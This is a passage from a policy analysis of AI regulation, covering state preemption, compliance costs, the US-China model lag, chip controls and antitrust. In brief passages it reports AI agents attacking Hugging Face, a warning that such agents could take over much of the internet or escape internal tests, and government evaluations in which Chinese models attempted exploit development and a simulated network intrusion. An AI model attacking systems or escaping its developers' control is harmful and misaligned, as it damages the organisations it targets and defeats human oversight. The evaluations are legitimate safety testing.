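
This would remove most of states' power to prevent harm from finished models but leave them some power to respond to it. Under the draft's broad definition of development, states could not require a test before release. For the same reason, they probably could not impose AB 1's assessment before internal use or SB 27's cap and waiting period. They could probably still order a company to withdraw a released model, or require it to be able to do so, because the draft exempts "post-deployment activities".

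Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework anyone has introduced, yet thinks it would do more harm than good as written. His main concern is that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks grow. The consumer group Public Citizen condemned the draft for stripping states of authority to protect consumers, workers and children. Bullock would accept a narrower exchange, in which federal duties on transparency, incidents and audits replaced only state laws on the same subjects. The later FRONTIER Act, from the same sponsors, comes close to that. It would remove most of the duplication that companies complain about and leave states free to deal with dangers Congress had not addressed.

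### Whether the rules favour large companies

A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes the common argument that regulation favours large companies over smaller rivals. It argues that the largest companies have compliance departments bigger than entire startups, so state AI laws are a manageable expense for them but "an insurmountable barrier to entry" for new companies.

Most of this charge does not apply to the frontier laws because of their exemptions. At the illustrative chip price used earlier, a training run large enough to reach SB 53's compute threshold costs about $139 million, so an ordinary startup never comes under the law. A company that reaches the threshold with less than $500 million in revenue must report serious incidents but, according to a California Legislature analysis, can publish a shorter, higher-level report on its models. A startup that builds a product on someone else's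 model usually has no duties under these laws. The Fortune commentary's argument is stronger against laws that require every user of AI to audit its systems for bias.

SB 53 also had no AI companies among its sponsors. Another California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill. Weaker duties save money for every developer the law covers, including the newest.

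Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, says AI needs some regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS found that these laws copy the leading companies' own practices, so complying costs those companies almost nothing, while a new competitor has to build the same procedures from scratch. The competitor can comply cheaply by copying xAI's short framework, but only because SB 53 requires so little. If states raise their standards, as the Carnegie reviewers recommend, new competitors will be at a greater disadvantage.

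The cost of compliance will fall mostly on companies that have just passed $500 million in revenue. They pay the same fixed costs as a company forty times their size and may have to compete with it for the few qualified auditors. California's voluntary audit law, SB 813, could add to the imbalance. Moses notes that an audit under it counts as relevant evidence if someone later sues the company over harm, and a rich developer can easily buy that protection. The state could reduce the advantage by subsidising audits for companies with revenue between $500 million and $2 billion. If ten companies qualified and each audit cost $1 million, paying half would cost the state $5 million a year.

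## Competition between companies and between countries

Compliance costs are small for the largest developers, so the more serious economic objection is that some rivals would not have to comply. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made this objection in an August 2026 online exchange reported by Fortune (2026). He wrote that an AI regulatory agency would create "long queues" of models awaiting approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not adopt the same constraints.

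The objection is a chain of four claims: a rule delays or removes an American model, its customers turn to a rival that the rule does not cover, the rival gains money and knowledge, and the United States eventually loses both its lead and its influence over safety. If any of these claims is false, the objection fails. The first does not hold for rules that require shutdown capability, because a developer can maintain it without delaying a release. For gates, suspensions and research limits, the strength of the objection depends largely on the size of the American lead.

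### How far Chinese models trail

In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the scores that best predicted which tasks each model solved. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 for ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

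CAISI converted the score into time by finding an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which had been released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own report had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because the center chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some unpublished tasks, which developers could not easily have trained on.

Two stronger Chinese models followed that summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and one from February in hacking. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared it with American models using an index of many benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculated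 the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023, using data up to December 2025.

| Estimate | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best at each date | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

These estimates all measure how long ago American models reached the Chinese model's present level. scaling01 also estimated that Chinese developers would need 8.6 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April. This forward-looking estimate is more uncertain because it assumes that current trends continue, but it is the better measure of the gap if the leader is accelerating.

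The gap between US and Chinese AI looks smaller when reports give it as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg's research arm for the 6 percent figure, which is for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. These percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on a science test where both scored near the maximum, and by 39 points on a set of difficult hacking problems.

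The ranking also changes quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Four to eight months is a reasonable range to assume for the lead in released models when testing the objection.

### How much of the lead a rule would use up

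The table shows the share of a lead that each measure would use up if Chinese developers kept their present pace. The fourth row uses the earlier example in which a three-month R&D deployment lag delays the tenth model by 112 days. In the fifth row, a cap on research compute is assumed to reduce output by 18 percent, as in the SB 27 example.

| Measure | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
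|---|---|---|---|
| 18-day suspension | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| 30-day release gate | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| 135-day suspension | All of it | 74% | 55% |
| Three-month lag, over ten models | 92% | 61% | 46% |
| Research 18 percent slower for a year | 54% | 36% | 27% |
| Six-month halt to research | All of it | All of it | 75% |

A 30-day gate shortens the lead by 30 days in total, not 30 days for every release, as long as research continues during the tests. A research limit shortens the lead further every year it lasts. The gate would do the same if developers waited for test results before starting the next model. In the earlier example, waiting cut research to three-quarters of its old speed, which would shorten the lead by three months every year.

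A release gate shortens the American lead in released products but not in internal capability. The internal lead is probably longer than published estimates suggest, because they compare models by release date. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, 105 days before the public got Fable 5, the first model of that class on general sale. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies were holding back their best ones that summer because of legal uncertainty, which made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

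The internal lead matters most if the danger is that China will be first to automate AI research or build new weapons with AI, and a gate on releases hardly threatens that lead. The lead in products matters more if the danger is that the world's companies and governments will come to run on Chinese models. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) considers the spread of American AI at least as important to competitiveness as staying at the cutting edge.

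### Whether customers moved after June

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best test of whether customers turn to rivals. Afterward, Maldonado called American AI "a revocable dependency" and described the suspension as a gift to Chinese developers of open-weight models, which no American authority can recall. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA, 2026), likewise argued that Chinese competitors gained ground while allies learned that Washington could cut off their access.

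European politicians reacted angrily. Christakis (2026) reports in *The Anthropic episode* that French politicians of the left and right treated the order as proof that Europe needed its own technology, and that Jordan Bardella urged support for the French developer Mistral. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, shares the concern about dependence but rejects the idea that Washington was targeting Europe. The models went offline in the United States too, and officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them for everyone. He thinks the order singled out foreigners because export law was the strongest tool immediately available.

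These writers show that people were alarmed, but give no figures for customers who left. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the following quarter, which rules out a mass departure, but new American customers could have replaced some foreign ones who left. Before the suspension, Amodei had said that Anthropic "almost never lost a deal" to Chinese competitors, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). An updated version of that claim for each country would be useful evidence, but Kimi K3 came out only 15 days after Fable 5 returned, so it would still be hard to tell whether customers had left because of the order or because they preferred Kimi K3.

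Chinese models attract customers for other reasons, chiefly their price. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that describes them as drastically cheaper. CAISI found a smaller advantage when it compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. Customers who need only that level of ability can therefore get a fairly cheap American model, and no Chinese model matches the best American ones.

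Rasser fears that every unpredictable pause pushes buyers toward Chinese suppliers, yet he wants a mandatory 30-day review before release. He argues that the review would run largely alongside tests developers already do, and that buyers can plan for a scheduled delay but not for a sudden loss of service. He also expects a government certificate to help sales abroad, just as FedRAMP, the federal security approval for cloud services, helped sales to American agencies. That comparison is only partly convincing, because the agencies had to follow federal rules and a foreign buyer may not trust an American certificate. But his distinction between a planned delay and a sudden withdrawal is sound, because a customer who has never had a new model can wait a month for it without rewriting any software.

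### What rivals gain

Even a small shift in customers could mean a lot of money for a Chinese developer. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. In the earlier illustration, Anthropic lost up to $460 million in sales during the suspension. If all of that had gone to Z.ai, the company would have received more than four times its 2025 revenue.

In practice it would have received much less. Customers can run an open-weight model themselves or rent it from any cloud company without paying the developer. Z.ai could also probably raise funds for research without winning Anthropic's customers, since its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock-market listing in January to $65 billion in July.

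Chips are harder to get than money. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic benefits when its rivals have fewer chips, but the claim fits the evidence on how much research depends on compute. In January 2026 the administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called "crazy" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

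American policy had become stricter by the end of the year. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires exporters to have a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using overseas data centres to run Nvidia chips they could not import. Nvidia will also require cloud companies outside the United States to run software that confirms where their chips are, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026).

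Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release improved as much as before, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed and fall another six months behind every year. If each release improved twice as much, Moonshot would keep its pace, and its newest model would be only three months older on average than under the current schedule.

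Either effect is larger than that of a 30-day gate on American releases. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. These are forecasts, and the one for Moonshot assumes the company loses all its overseas chips. But they suggest that a government worried about its lead can protect it better by enforcing chip controls than by rejecting a month of safety tests.

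Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American developers slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and part depends on the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in Chinese research.

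If American models improved more slowly, the part of Chinese progress that depends on them would probably slow too. Suppose that part is a third of the total and slows by the same percentage as American research. A year in which American research ran 18 percent slower would then shorten the US lead by 1.4 months instead of 2.2. A release gate would also slow Chinese progress, because nobody outside the company could copy a new model during the tests. Better protection against distillation would reduce both effects, because less of China's progress would depend on American models, but it would also slow that progress directly.

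### China's rules and influence over safety

China restricts AI models, though Sacks is right that it is unlikely to copy American rules. The main text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

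The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. China's government can therefore suspend public services without restricting internal research, much as American supporters of rules on release propose. But the Chinese rules mainly concern illegal content, including political speech, and have no threshold for catastrophic harm. They also do not cover services that Chinese companies offer only to foreigners, so a Chinese developer that sells abroad may face no equivalent of an American safety rule on release. An order from Beijing also could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

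This makes the last claim in the chain partly true. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. Chinese models also have weaker safeguards. CAISI asked the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to develop software exploits in ten tasks, and it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the same test. A customer who switched to it would be using a less restricted model.

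However, a lead alone does not produce influence, because other countries cannot adopt American safety rules that do not exist. Rasser proposes that allies recognise one another's security evaluations, so that a company needs only one review. This would require the United States to have a review that allies could recognise. China's leaders also have their own reasons to want some control over AI. ABC News reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that hostile groups could use models like Claude and GPT to find and exploit security flaws. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

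### What an accident would cost

The main reply to the competitiveness objection is that an accident could cost more than a delay. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $300 billion and a 30-day gate cost American developers $10 billion a year in sales, the gate would have to reduce the yearly chance of such an accident by more than 3.3 percentage points to be worth its cost. That is a large reduction, and a gate might not achieve it if the agents escaped during internal tests.

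An accident could also erase the American lead over China. If it halted American AI for 20 months, as long as the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded, the halt would last two and a half times as long as an eight-month lead. So even someone who cares only about staying ahead of China has a reason to accept a short delay that makes a long one less likely.

This reply is limited because American rules do not prevent misuse of Chinese models. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, co-written by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies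 only to small, poorly protected organisations.

Once an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, attackers no longer need the American model that a safety rule held back. Import AI (2026) reports the British institute's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. A safety rule on American models therefore delays hackers by roughly that long. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair their software, as the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing did with early access to Mythos, and much less valuable if they just wait. For accidents that only the most advanced models can cause, the rule works for as long as American companies are alone at the frontier.

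### Why one company hesitates to slow down alone

American companies also fear losing ground to one another. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

In a simple example of this pressure, two companies can each slow their research for three months. Slowing costs a company $0.5 billion in later sales, and if its rival does not slow too, it loses another $3 billion of business to that rival. Each company that slows also reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and that reduction is worth $1 billion to each of the two companies. The table gives one company's gain or loss compared with neither company slowing.

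| | Rival slows | Rival does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | Gains $1.5 billion | Loses $2.5 billion |
| Company does not slow | Gains $4 billion | No change |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $2.5 billion better off if it does not slow. The rival is in the same position, so neither slows, although each would gain $1.5 billion if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A law can solve it by making it more expensive to continue at full speed. In this example, the expected penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion. SB 27's fixed fine of $1 million a day would come to only $90 million over three months for one violation. Unless a court ordered the company to stop, most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from the bill's alternative fine, a percentage of revenue that legislators have left blank.

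Companies sometimes slow down on their own. Linford reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. OpenAI then published its own limits but named no role for government. In late September, six competing developers had signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House that did not require outside audits. A company may accept a few weeks' delay to protect its reputation or because its own models have frightened it, but Anthropic's example suggests it will be reluctant to accept a much longer one.

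Equal rules mostly preserve the order in which domestic companies release their models. If one developer finishes a model on June 1 and another on June 15, a 30-day review before release moves their releases to July 1 and July 15. If evaluators took 40 days over the leader's model because it was the first of its kind, its release would move to July 11 and its lead would shrink from 14 days to four. Caps and fixed costs also affect companies of different sizes unequally, as the earlier examples showed.

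Preserving the current order benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei admits that leading the field makes it easier to set an example but also speeds up everyone else. Both points are good reasons for a legislature to write the common rule and for someone other than the leading company to check compliance, but neither refutes the case for having one.

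### Antitrust law and private agreements

Companies could try to escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers. Huamani reports their claim that the companies made an illegal agreement on September 12, the day Amodei published his first essay on slowing down and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. The subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

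The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement. Public replies to an essay may show only that several executives held the same opinion, and a company can legally decide on its own to slow down. The plaintiffs may also have difficulty showing harm, because the companies released several better models that autumn.

A detailed private pact would be easier to challenge in court, and a good motive might not protect it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that antitrust law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to limit how fast they do research because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. An agreement to share information about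 jailbreaks or use common tests would carry much less legal risk, because it need not limit how fast anyone develops new models.

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Companies would know from guidance what the government was unlikely to prosecute, but customers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses.

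A statute avoids most of these difficulties, because developers that slow down to comply with a law have not agreed with one another to do so. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that jointly ask for such a law. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that even the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.
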